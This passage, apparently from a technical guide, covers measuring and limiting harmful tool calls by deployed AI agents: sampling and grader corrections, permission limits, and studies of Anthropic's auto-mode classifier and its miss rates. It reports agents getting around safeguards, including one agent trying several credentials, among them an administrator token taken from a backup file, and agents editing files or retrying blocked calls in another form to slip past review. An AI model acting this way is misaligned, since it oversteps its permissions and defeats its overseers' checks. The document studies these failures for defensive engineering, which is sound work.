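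Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once *f* exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, *f* is 99 percent of the measured rate, so the operator needs a correction, but this one is too imprecise to use.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged calls

A two-phase design avoids the need to know *f*. The grader sorts the calls first, and then people review all the flagged calls and a random sample of the rest. If they find *k* harmful calls among the flagged ones and *j* in a sample of 3,000 unflagged ones, the estimate for the day is

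*k* + 998,991 × *j*/3,000.

On a typical day, people confirm nine harmful calls among the flagged calls and find none in the sample. Reviewing the false alarms takes time, but they no longer distort the count.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged calls. None of the 3,000 sampled were harmful, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the share that are harmful, or about 1,000 of the 998,991. The operator can say only that the service made between nine and about 1,000 harmful calls that day. A sample of this size has a 0.3 percent chance of including the one harmful call that the grader missed, which would raise the estimated total to 342.

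Reviewers also make mistakes, and the estimate multiplies each mistake in the sample by 333. If they wrongly mark one good call in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false failures, which add about 1,000 to the estimate. A second person should therefore check every call marked harmful.

### Sampling by risk

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of calls if they concentrate on those that could do serious damage. They can use stratified sampling on logs, as in tests before release, by dividing the unflagged calls into groups by risk. The numbers in the following table are invented, except for the share of irreversible calls, which is the share Anthropic found in its own traffic. A call that fits several groups is counted in the highest-risk one, and the table omits the few flagged calls.

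| Group | Calls per day | Reviewed | Weight | Upper bound on harmful calls if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible calls, such as deletions and payments | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 24 |
| Calls to tools added in the past month | 10,000 | 300 | 33 | 100 |
| Other writes | 92,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 276 |
| Reads of more than 1,000 rows | 20,000 | 400 | 50 | 150 |
| Everything else | 870,000 | 300 | 2,900 | 8,700 |

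A reviewed call's weight here is the number of calls it represents, so one harmful call found in the last group would add 2,900 to the estimated total.

A plain random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 24 irreversible calls, and if all 24 were clean, as many as 940 of the day's 8,000 could still be harmful. The split reduces that upper bound from 940 to 24, but it raises the upper bound for all missed failures from about 1,000 to 8,700, because they could all be in the last group. The split is still the better choice if the last group consists of small reads and harmless lookups.

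Unequal weights also reduce the precision of the overall rate. Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, calculated from the weight *a* of each reviewed item:

(Σ *a*)² / Σ *a*².

By this measure, the 3,000 reviews in the table are worth about 395 random ones for estimating the overall rate.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using fixed groups. The chance is proportional to the item's views multiplied by a risk score from another model. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that even the safest-looking items have some chance of selection. In production, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the samples. In a simulation with a base rate of 0.5 percent, it narrowed the interval by about 46 percent. But when Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times wider than with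 the plain score, because a few items had very large weights.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. As *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains, a person makes the final decision on every sampled item, so the classifier affects only which items people see. In Pinterest's simulation, a badly degraded score widened the interval by 63 percent but shifted the estimate by less than 0.3 percent.

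An operator comparing two tools or two customers should draw a separate sample for each, because a classifier may err more often on one than on the other. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), a study of Reddit comments, raises this concern about forums and uses separate samples for the two types it compares.

### Failures that share a task or a customer

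Harmful calls often come in groups, so confidence intervals that assume independent failures are too narrow. Suppose a month's reviews find 30 harmful calls, 20 of which affect one customer whose account number begins with a zero. Assuming independence, a 95 percent interval would run from about 20 to 41. It should be wider, because the 30 calls come from only 11 separate problems.

A cluster bootstrap allows for this. The operator draws customers at random from the data, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original, and counts the harmful calls on it. The operator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the counts as the interval. Here the interval runs from about 6 to 74, because the affected customer is missing from some lists and appears three or four times on others.

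The method can also account for grader error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To correct for its errors on 65,704 pairs, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates for the grader and applying the Rogan-Gladen formula.

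If the sample contains no failures, every resampled list will also contain none, and the interval will wrongly run from zero to zero. The operator should then use the rule of three, counting clean tasks or customers instead of calls.

### Newer corrections for model graders

Prediction-powered inference corrects a grader without estimating *r* and *f* separately. The operator takes the share of all traffic that the grader flags and subtracts its average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

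estimate = flagged in traffic − (flagged in sample − harmful in sample).

Each term is a share of calls. A refined version, PPI++, limits the grader's influence with a factor λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = harmful in sample + λ × (flagged in traffic − flagged in sample).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on real votes in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. They treated about 40 to 50 votes per comparison as known, had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest, and calculated 90 percent intervals for how often one model won:

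| Method | Interval width in percentage points | How often the interval contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | not comparable | from nearly always to never |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 | always |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 | slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 | about 90% |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless, so PPI++ was clearly the best. Lee and colleagues defend the older Rogan-Gladen correction because, in their simulations, it remained unbiased when failures were more or less common in the labelled data than in the traffic, while prediction-powered inference became biased. An operator can avoid this bias by drawing the labelled sample from the same period's traffic.

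A grader may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on similar votes, and none gave a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together, and restrict the error rates to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or about 30 percent when they also grouped the data by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

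Reusing an old correction for a new model can be worse than using no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality as *J* = *r* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better one appear worse, with high apparent confidence. An operator who changes the agent's model should recheck the grader on the new model's calls.

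The example grader can't measure a rate of one in 100,000, even though its *J* of 0.899 is far higher than any in Fiedler's biology and maths tests. The newer methods don't overcome this problem. Chen and colleagues simulated only true rates between 10 and 90 percent. In the example service, a random sample of 3,000 calls contains about three false flags. Prediction-powered inference estimates 342 harmful calls a day if the sample happens to contain two, and −658 if it contains five. PPI++ avoids these swings by setting λ to about 0.009, which gives the grader almost no weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human sample.

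These corrections are more useful for common failures. If 5 percent of calls were over-broad reads, about 98 percent of the same grader's flags would be correct, and a few hundred human labels would be enough to check the grader.

### Signals that need no grader

Some evidence of failure appears in the logs without anyone judging the calls:

| Signal | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
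| Schema rejections | Malformed calls and invented tools | Well-formed calls with wrong values |
| Undo actions, such as reversed refunds and restored files | Errors that somebody noticed and could reverse | Irreversible harm and unnoticed errors |
| Rows returned compared with rows used | Missing filters and some faulty joins | Unnecessary columns, and narrow queries for the wrong customer |
| User corrections, such as "no, the other order" | Misread requests | Harm to people outside the conversation |
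| Support tickets | Harm that customers notice and report | Most over-broad reads |

Software can count the rows used by checking which returned records appear in the agent's answer or later calls. The unfiltered orders query returned 1,200,000 rows, of which the agent used three. A request for last month's total sales also reads many rows and produces a single number, so the operator should compare queries only within the same kind of task.

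The number of complaints is a poor substitute for a failure rate. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that were of policy-violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some users never report what they see, and others were looking for the violating content.

Tickets can still help check the grader. Suppose they lead to 60 confirmed harmful calls in one month, and the grader had already flagged 54 of them. The grader's catch rate is then about 90 percent, with an interval from 80 to 96 percent. If people confirmed 270 harmful calls among all the grader's flags that month, the total number of harmful calls is about 270/0.9, or 300, with a range from 281 to 340.

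Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch failures that customers report and failures they don't. If customers and the grader both miss the same kind of failure, such as a quiet data disclosure, the true total is higher than the estimate.

### A month's result with an interval

Over a month, the two-phase design becomes much more informative. Suppose reviewers check all the flagged calls, 3,000 random unflagged calls a day, and another 1,000 irreversible calls a day. After 30 days and 30 million calls, the operator of the example service could report the following:

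- Reviewers confirmed 270 harmful calls among about 30,000 flagged ones, including three irreversible ones.
- They found no harmful call among 90,000 random unflagged calls, so the grader missed at most about 1,000 in the month.
- The harmful rate is therefore between 0.9 and 4.2 per 100,000 calls. If each harmful call occurred in a different task, that is between one in 5,600 tasks and one in 1,200.
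- They found no harm in the additional sample of 30,000 irreversible calls, so the grader missed at most about 24 irreversible failures. The total is between three and 27, or between one and nine per 10 million calls.
- Support tickets suggest a harmful rate close to one per 100,000, assuming that customers and the grader don't miss the same failures.

The report should also state the definition of a failure, the share of traffic that reviewers were allowed to read, and the versions of the agent and the grader. Together, the reviewers check about 150,000 calls a month. At one minute per call, that takes 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time reviewers.

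## Limiting what a bad call can do

Testing can't rule out irreversible harm in the example service, but an operator can reduce the damage in other ways. The average damage per day is

*N* × *p* × *u* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of calls, *p* the chance that a call is harmful, *u* the share of harmful calls that get past every check, and *c* the average cost of one that does. Clearer instructions, fewer tools and constrained decoding reduce *p*. Reviewing calls before they run reduces *u*, and narrow permissions, caps and backups reduce *c*.

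Halving any of these three factors halves the average damage, but the worst case depends mainly on the limits that determine *c*. A better model and a better reviewer both make it less likely that an agent deletes the customer database. If the agent deletes it anyway, the company's backups determine whether it loses an hour of orders or all of them.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A limit is more dependable if the database, payment system or cloud provider enforces it, because it then applies however the agent words the call. A written instruction can't enforce a limit, because the model may not follow it. In 56 of the 290 public reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses, the model failed to follow an instruction, sometimes because the software had dropped it from a long conversation. Filters on the wording of commands are also unreliable, because a rule that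 blocks the deletion command "rm" doesn't block "unlink", "find -delete" or a line of Python that does the same thing.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with and without a gate on the server that refused destructive requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and no agent got past it. Without the gate, under a neutral rules file, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These numbers are small, and the paper draws no conclusion from them. In one run, an agent tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused its request seven times, whereas a written rule would probably not have stopped it.

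These are the main limits, the failures they bound and their costs:

| Limit | Failure it bounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential that expires after the task | Calls that affect the wrong customer, system or type of operation | Software to issue credentials; tasks with a valid wider need stop |
| Read-only replica (a copy of the database that refuses changes) | Accidental changes during lookups; slow queries on the live system | A second server; recent changes may be missing |
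| Row cap | Unfiltered queries and bulk changes | Valid large reports need another route |
| Spending cap | Oversized or repeated payments | Someone has to handle exceptions |
| Query timeout | Queries that slow the database for everyone | Slow but valid queries fail |
| Dry run | Unexpected side effects of a command | Delay, and a safe copy to run it on |
| Delayed deletion | Deletions that someone notices in time | Storage; data that a customer wants erased stays longer |
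| Separate backups | Deleted or overwritten data | Storage and practice restores; changes since the last backup are lost |
| Idempotency key | A retried call that acts twice | The receiving system has to store the keys |

A narrow credential can stop errors that a schema can't detect. Suppose customer 4871 logs in, and ordinary software gives the agent a credential that works for 15 minutes and only for that customer. A refund to customer 4817 fails, whatever caused the wrong number. If the database applies the same restriction to reads, the unfiltered orders query returns only customer 4871's orders. The query could still return unnecessary columns, so the credential should restrict columns too. It should also restrict the types of operation, which the token in the PocketOS case did not do.

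A cap of 100 rows blocks the query for all 1,200,000 orders but not a query for three of the wrong customer's orders. When a query exceeds the cap, the database should return an error rather than the first 100 rows, which the agent might mistake for the complete list.

Spending caps should apply to the whole service as well as to each task. An agent stuck in a loop could repeat a $40 refund 500 times and pay out $20,000. A cap of $200 per task would stop it after five refunds. But a faulty release could affect every task, and if 50,000 tasks a day each reached the $200 cap, the service would pay out $10 million a day.

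Timeouts and replicas can cause new errors. A change that times out halfway may leave some records altered, unless the database undoes the whole change. A replica may be several seconds behind the live system, so an agent that checks a replica for a recent refund may not find it and may issue it again.

An idempotency key prevents that second payment:

1. Before the first attempt, ordinary software creates a key for the intended refund, for example from the order and ticket numbers.
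2. The payment system makes the refund and stores the key with the result.
3. If another call arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the stored result and pays nothing.

The idempotency key for a refund has to stay the same across attempts. If the model generates a new one each time, the payment system will treat every retry as a new refund. The key also can't correct a first refund that went to the wrong customer.

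Delayed deletion and backups protect data over different periods. The 48-hour delay that Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion helps only if someone notices a deletion within that time. It doesn't help when an agent overwrites a file, because nothing is deleted. Backups cover both overwrites and deletions noticed too late, as long as the agent's credentials don't give it access to the backups. With hourly backups, a company can still lose up to an hour of changes.

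### Running a command before approving it

A reviewer who reads only the text of a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. A file in each project defines what "clean" does, so the command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another.

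Their system, Caper, therefore runs each command before approving it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted.
3. It condenses the record to a report of a few kilobytes.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
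5. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless name deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The results, in percent, depended on what the approving model could read:

| Information for the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
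|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6 | not applicable |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Using predicted effects prevented about as much harm as using observed ones, with a difference of only four tasks. But without observed effects, the approving model could avoid most of the harm only by blocking more than half of the harmless commands.

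In a separate benchmark, approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the container added about half a second per allowed command. Checking all 20 calls in a task this way would add more than a minute, so the example service might check only calls that change something. Caper also can't undo effects outside the container. The PocketOS deletion was a web request to a cloud provider, so a dry run would have shown an attempted connection but not the data loss.

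Databases offer a simpler safeguard for changes to records. Software starts a transaction (a group of changes that the database can still cancel), runs the change and counts the affected rows. If the task concerns one order and the count is 1,200,000, the software cancels the transaction.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since release 2.1.283. Anthropic describes three routes for a tool call:

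- Reads and searches run without review, as do calls that match a narrow rule set by the user.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because version control can usually restore the old version.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is a language model with instructions about which actions to block. In the first stage, it answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. If it blocks the call, the second stage examines the same text with written reasoning and makes the final decision.

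The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier also performed worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included both the explanations and the results. But without the results, it can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. If customer 4871 gives that number in the request, the classifier can detect a refund issued to 4817 by mistake, but if the agent had to look up the number by email address, the classifier has nothing to compare it with.

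When the software blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions:

| | Good calls blocked (false positives) | Overeager actions allowed (false negatives) |
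|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, the first stage alone would block about 85,000 good calls a day in the example service and let 0.7 harmful calls through. Adding the second stage would reduce the number of good calls blocked to about 4,000 a day but increase the number of harmful calls let through to 1.7.

The false negative rate is much less certain than the false positive rate. If 17 percent means 9 of the 52 actions, the exact binomial method gives a 95 percent interval from 8 to 30 percent. The interval for the false positive rate runs only from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

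The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. If such actions are harder to recognise, the true false negative rate is higher than 17 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a related remark as permission. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried different instructions to fix the problem but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

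### People who approve almost everything

The human review that auto mode replaced was often not careful. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, although this doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern safe commands. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to read plans more critically than requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than any danger in the plan.

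A research vendor hired by Anthropic directly measured the attention of 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent.

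The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's results didn't change with the length of the session.

The study also shows that a person who clicks through prompts adds little to the classifier. Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of these. They would have stopped about 16 if they had been as likely to catch the commands the classifier allowed as the ones it blocked.

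These results don't apply to every kind of human review. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and a developer with a live database at stake might have read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to judge than the 52 real actions. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, mainly because he is concerned about prompt injection.

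Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model judged how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleted rows in a production database, resulted from actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

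This is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse, with serious harm in 0.072 percent of all its sessions, compared with 0.063 percent for manual mode. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran or commissioned all these tests, so independent results are especially valuable.

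An operator can also make human review worse by asking for too much of it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 percent. Of 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be difficult, 83 needed approval or blocking. Of those 83, 57 percent got through when the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, compared with 42 percent when software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64 percent of the actions.

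Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's testers did tire, but they also missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early on, so the assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is too favourable.

Even with that assumption, people can check only a small part of the traffic. If a reviewer stayed careful for 25 calls a day, the 8,000 irreversible calls in the example service would require 320 reviewers. The operator would have to reserve human review for a few dozen calls, such as bulk deletions or refunds above the cap. The operator would also have to show the reviewer the original request and the expected effect as well as the command.

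### Why another test found 81 percent

An independent test of auto mode produced a far worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. The requests were to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete old build files. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the unauthorised actions (95 percent interval 74 to 87 percent). Chance can't explain the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two intervals are far apart.

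Part of the difference comes from actions that never reach the classifier. Combining the paper's percentages with the counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives this breakdown:

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70% |
| File edits inside the project, without review | 51 | 51 | 100% |
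| Total | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Agents often edited a file when the command they expected to use was missing. For example, an agent that can't find the program for cancelling a job might edit the file that records the job's status. Auto mode allows such edits because version control can reverse them, but reverting the file doesn't undo what another program did after reading it.

The classifier still missed 70 percent of the actions it did review, most likely because the requests were hard and tested its known weakness of mistaking a related remark for permission. It also blocked 32 percent of the authorised actions it reviewed, a higher rate than on ordinary traffic. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

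Errors with a single target were the hardest to catch. According to Machine Heart, auto mode missed 94 percent of unauthorised actions when the request concerned one object and 78 percent when it covered the widest range. A refund to one wrong customer looks more like the single-object case, so 17 percent may be too optimistic for the example service. The test was in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. The later results don't cover the same ambiguous requests.

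### Asking the model three times

As described earlier, executing the majority's choice from several attempts makes occasional slips rarer. How much rarer depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each attempt is wrong with probability *p*. If errors are independent and wrong attempts always agree with each other, which is the worst case, a majority of three is wrong with probability

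3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

For an error rate of one in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million. But if half of the errors come from a shared cause, such as the mislabelled database field mentioned earlier, voting doesn't remove that half, and the error rate falls only to about 5 in 10,000. In the example service, voting would cut harmful calls from ten a day to one in nine years if all errors were independent, but only to five a day if half were shared.

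Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how far voting can go under good conditions. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move:

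1. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the history.
2. It produced the next move and the resulting position.
3. The software discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.
4. It kept requesting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If an answer is correct with probability *q*, and all wrong answers are the same, the correct one gains a lead of *k* votes first with probability

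*q*^*k* / (*q*^*k* + (1 − *q*)^*k*).

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps. A run of a million steps would then have about a 0.1 percent chance of containing an error. With only one attempt at each step, the run would almost certainly contain one. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake.

However, the errors were not fully independent. If every step had been equally difficult, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers removed many of the shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

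Voting is also much easier on the puzzle than on an agent's work. Every step has one correct answer under the given strategy, and the software can check whether two answers match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and explored the harder problem of dividing up an unfamiliar task only in preliminary experiments. A refund agent isn't given a strategy for every request, and two different SQL queries may both be correct.

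Voting on every call would at least triple the number of model requests. If the example service voted only on its 8,000 irreversible calls a day, it would need 16,000 extra requests, less than 2 percent of the total. When all three attempts differ, the software can refuse the call and have the agent ask the customer.

### What remains in the example service

The residual rate is the rate of harmful outcomes that remains after all checks and limits. If a classifier like Anthropic's reviewed every call in the example service and missed 17 percent of the harmful ones, harmful calls would fall from ten a day to 1.7, and irreversible ones from 36 or 37 a year to about six. The classifier would also block about 4,000 good calls a day.

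The result depends heavily on the share of harmful calls that the classifier misses:

| Source of the miss rate | Missed | Harmful calls per day | Irreversible calls per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 100% | 10 | 36 or 37 |
| Anthropic's commands for the 1,053 testers | 11% | 1.1 | 4 |
| Anthropic's 52 real actions | 17% | 1.7 | 6 |
| The same, lower and upper end of the interval | 8% and 30% | 0.8 and 3 | 3 and 11 |
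| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81% | 8.1 | 30 |

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier works as well on refunds and customer records as on coding. Nobody has tested this.
- It misses the same share of reversible and irreversible errors.
- It reviews every call, including the types that skip review in Claude Code.
- Agents don't repeat a blocked call in another form. If they always tried up to three times, and each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, 43 percent of harmful calls would succeed, or 4.3 a day.
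- A wrongly blocked call does no harm of its own, although in practice a customer may have to wait for a refund.

With 20 calls per task, about 8 percent of tasks would contain at least one wrongly blocked call. In Claude Code, the agent usually finds another way, so most of these blocks lead only to a retry. Sending every blocked call to a person would be a mistake, because only about one in 480 would be harmful. If the reviewers approved dangerous calls as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would let through seven of the eight harmful calls that the classifier had stopped each day, and the number of harmful calls getting through would rise from 1.7 a day to almost nine.

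The operator could instead have the classifier review only calls that change something. With the traffic mix assumed earlier, that is about 100,000 calls a day, and wrongly blocked calls would fall to about 400 a day. Only narrow credentials and row caps would then limit harmful reads.

Limits on damage reduce the total further. Suppose four of the six remaining irreversible calls a year are deletions, and a 48-hour delay lets staff reverse 90 percent of those. Between two and three irreversible failures a year would remain, mostly payments and data disclosures, which the delay doesn't affect.

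## Setting a tolerable rate and acting when it is exceeded

With a classifier and delayed deletion, the example service would still have two or three irreversible failures a year. Its operator has to decide whether that rate is tolerable and what to do if it rises. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, make such decisions with error budgets.

### How an error budget works

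Google's *Embracing Risk* describes setting a service-level objective (SLO), a target for a set period, such as answering 99.9 percent of requests correctly. The error budget is the remaining 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures per million requests. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget is left.

Google doesn't aim for a 100 percent success rate, because each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. It compares the cost of an improvement with its value. If a service earns $1 million, raising its success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 percent brings in about $900, so the work is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

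Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), if a service exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must review it and plan at least one top-priority repair.

Stopping releases works well for ordinary software because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages. An agent can also get worse without a release, because the provider changes something or customers ask for different things. A release freeze should therefore never block a change that narrows the agent's permissions or restores an earlier version.

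### Why one budget misleads

Suppose the example service had a single SLO of 99.9 percent for all calls. It makes 30 million calls a month, so the monthly budget would be 30,000 failures. A thousand formatting errors that the agent repairs itself would use 3 percent of the budget, while a single call that deletes the customer database would use 0.003 percent.

A single budget suits many web services because a failed request usually loses only about the value of that request, but a bad tool call can do harm that far outweighs the value of the task. Google draws a similar distinction for an app that stores contacts. Engineers should quickly fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the repair.

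### Limits for the example service

An operator can start from the expected loss, which is the number of failures multiplied by their average cost. The costs and the number of harmless errors below are invented, and the other numbers describe one month of the example service without any checks:

| Severity | Failures | Cost of each | Expected loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless error that the agent repairs | 300,000 | $0.01 | $3,000 | 600,000 a month |
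| Reversible harm | 297 | $50 | $14,850 | 350 a month |
| Irreversible harm | 3 | $20,000 | $60,000 | An expected 3 a year, and one customer per call |

Irreversible failures make up 0.001 percent of the total but 77 percent of the expected loss. They include disclosures of another customer's data, which nobody can undo.

The limit for reversible harm has to be higher than the usual monthly number, because the service would exceed a limit of 297 by chance in about half of all months. It would exceed a limit of 350 in about one month in 800.

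The operator can also use expected loss to decide which checks are worth adding. At these costs, a classifier that misses 17 percent of harmful calls would save about $750,000 a year. But it would also block 4,000 good calls a day, and if each delay costs 50 cents, these false alarms would cost $730,000 a year, nearly as much as the classifier saves. Checking only calls that change something would reduce that cost to $73,000, but the operator would lose the savings from blocking harmful reads.

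But an average cost can hide a loss that the company would not survive. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 irreversible failures cost $10,000 each and the other costs $10 million. The average is still about $20,000, and the $10 million failure would occur about once in 27 years. No saving elsewhere would make up for that failure if it bankrupted the company or destroyed records that customers depend on.

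The example service therefore needs a hard ceiling for irreversible harm, in two parts. The expected number of irreversible failures may not exceed three a year, and no single call may be able to do irreversible harm to more than one customer. The operator can't release the service without checks, because it would have 36 or 37 such failures a year. The operator has to apply the yearly limit to the estimated rate rather than to each year's count, because a service that averages 2.5 failures a year would still have four or more in about a quarter of years. The operator can check the limit of one customer per call without counting failures, by testing what each credential allows, and the token in the PocketOS case would have failed that test.

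### What makes aviation's numbers credible

Aviation also sets limits by severity. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these approximate limits for large aircraft:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
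| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure applies to each way an aircraft can fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may therefore occur at most once in a billion hours.

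Nobody proves such a figure by testing alone. The FAA calls its numbers guidelines and says meeting them may not be enough. A manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and must consider causes that could make several parts fail together. When a system is too complex to test completely, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the manufacturer defines all the system's requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them.

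The industrial standard IEC 61508 similarly uses safety integrity levels to tie the target failure probability to the consequences of a dangerous failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that the standard also covers how the system was developed and how well its built-in diagnostics detect faults.

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the classical definition of reliability relies on three things that agents lack:

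- A clear definition of failure. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route.
- A known mix of demands. An agent may meet websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.
- Fixed operating conditions. The software, data and users around an agent keep changing.

An operator can supply part of this by narrowing the agent's job. A refund agent with five tools, a written definition of harm and a fixed model version is closer to a certifiable system than a general assistant with shell access, but it still lacks a complete set of requirements against which to verify the model.

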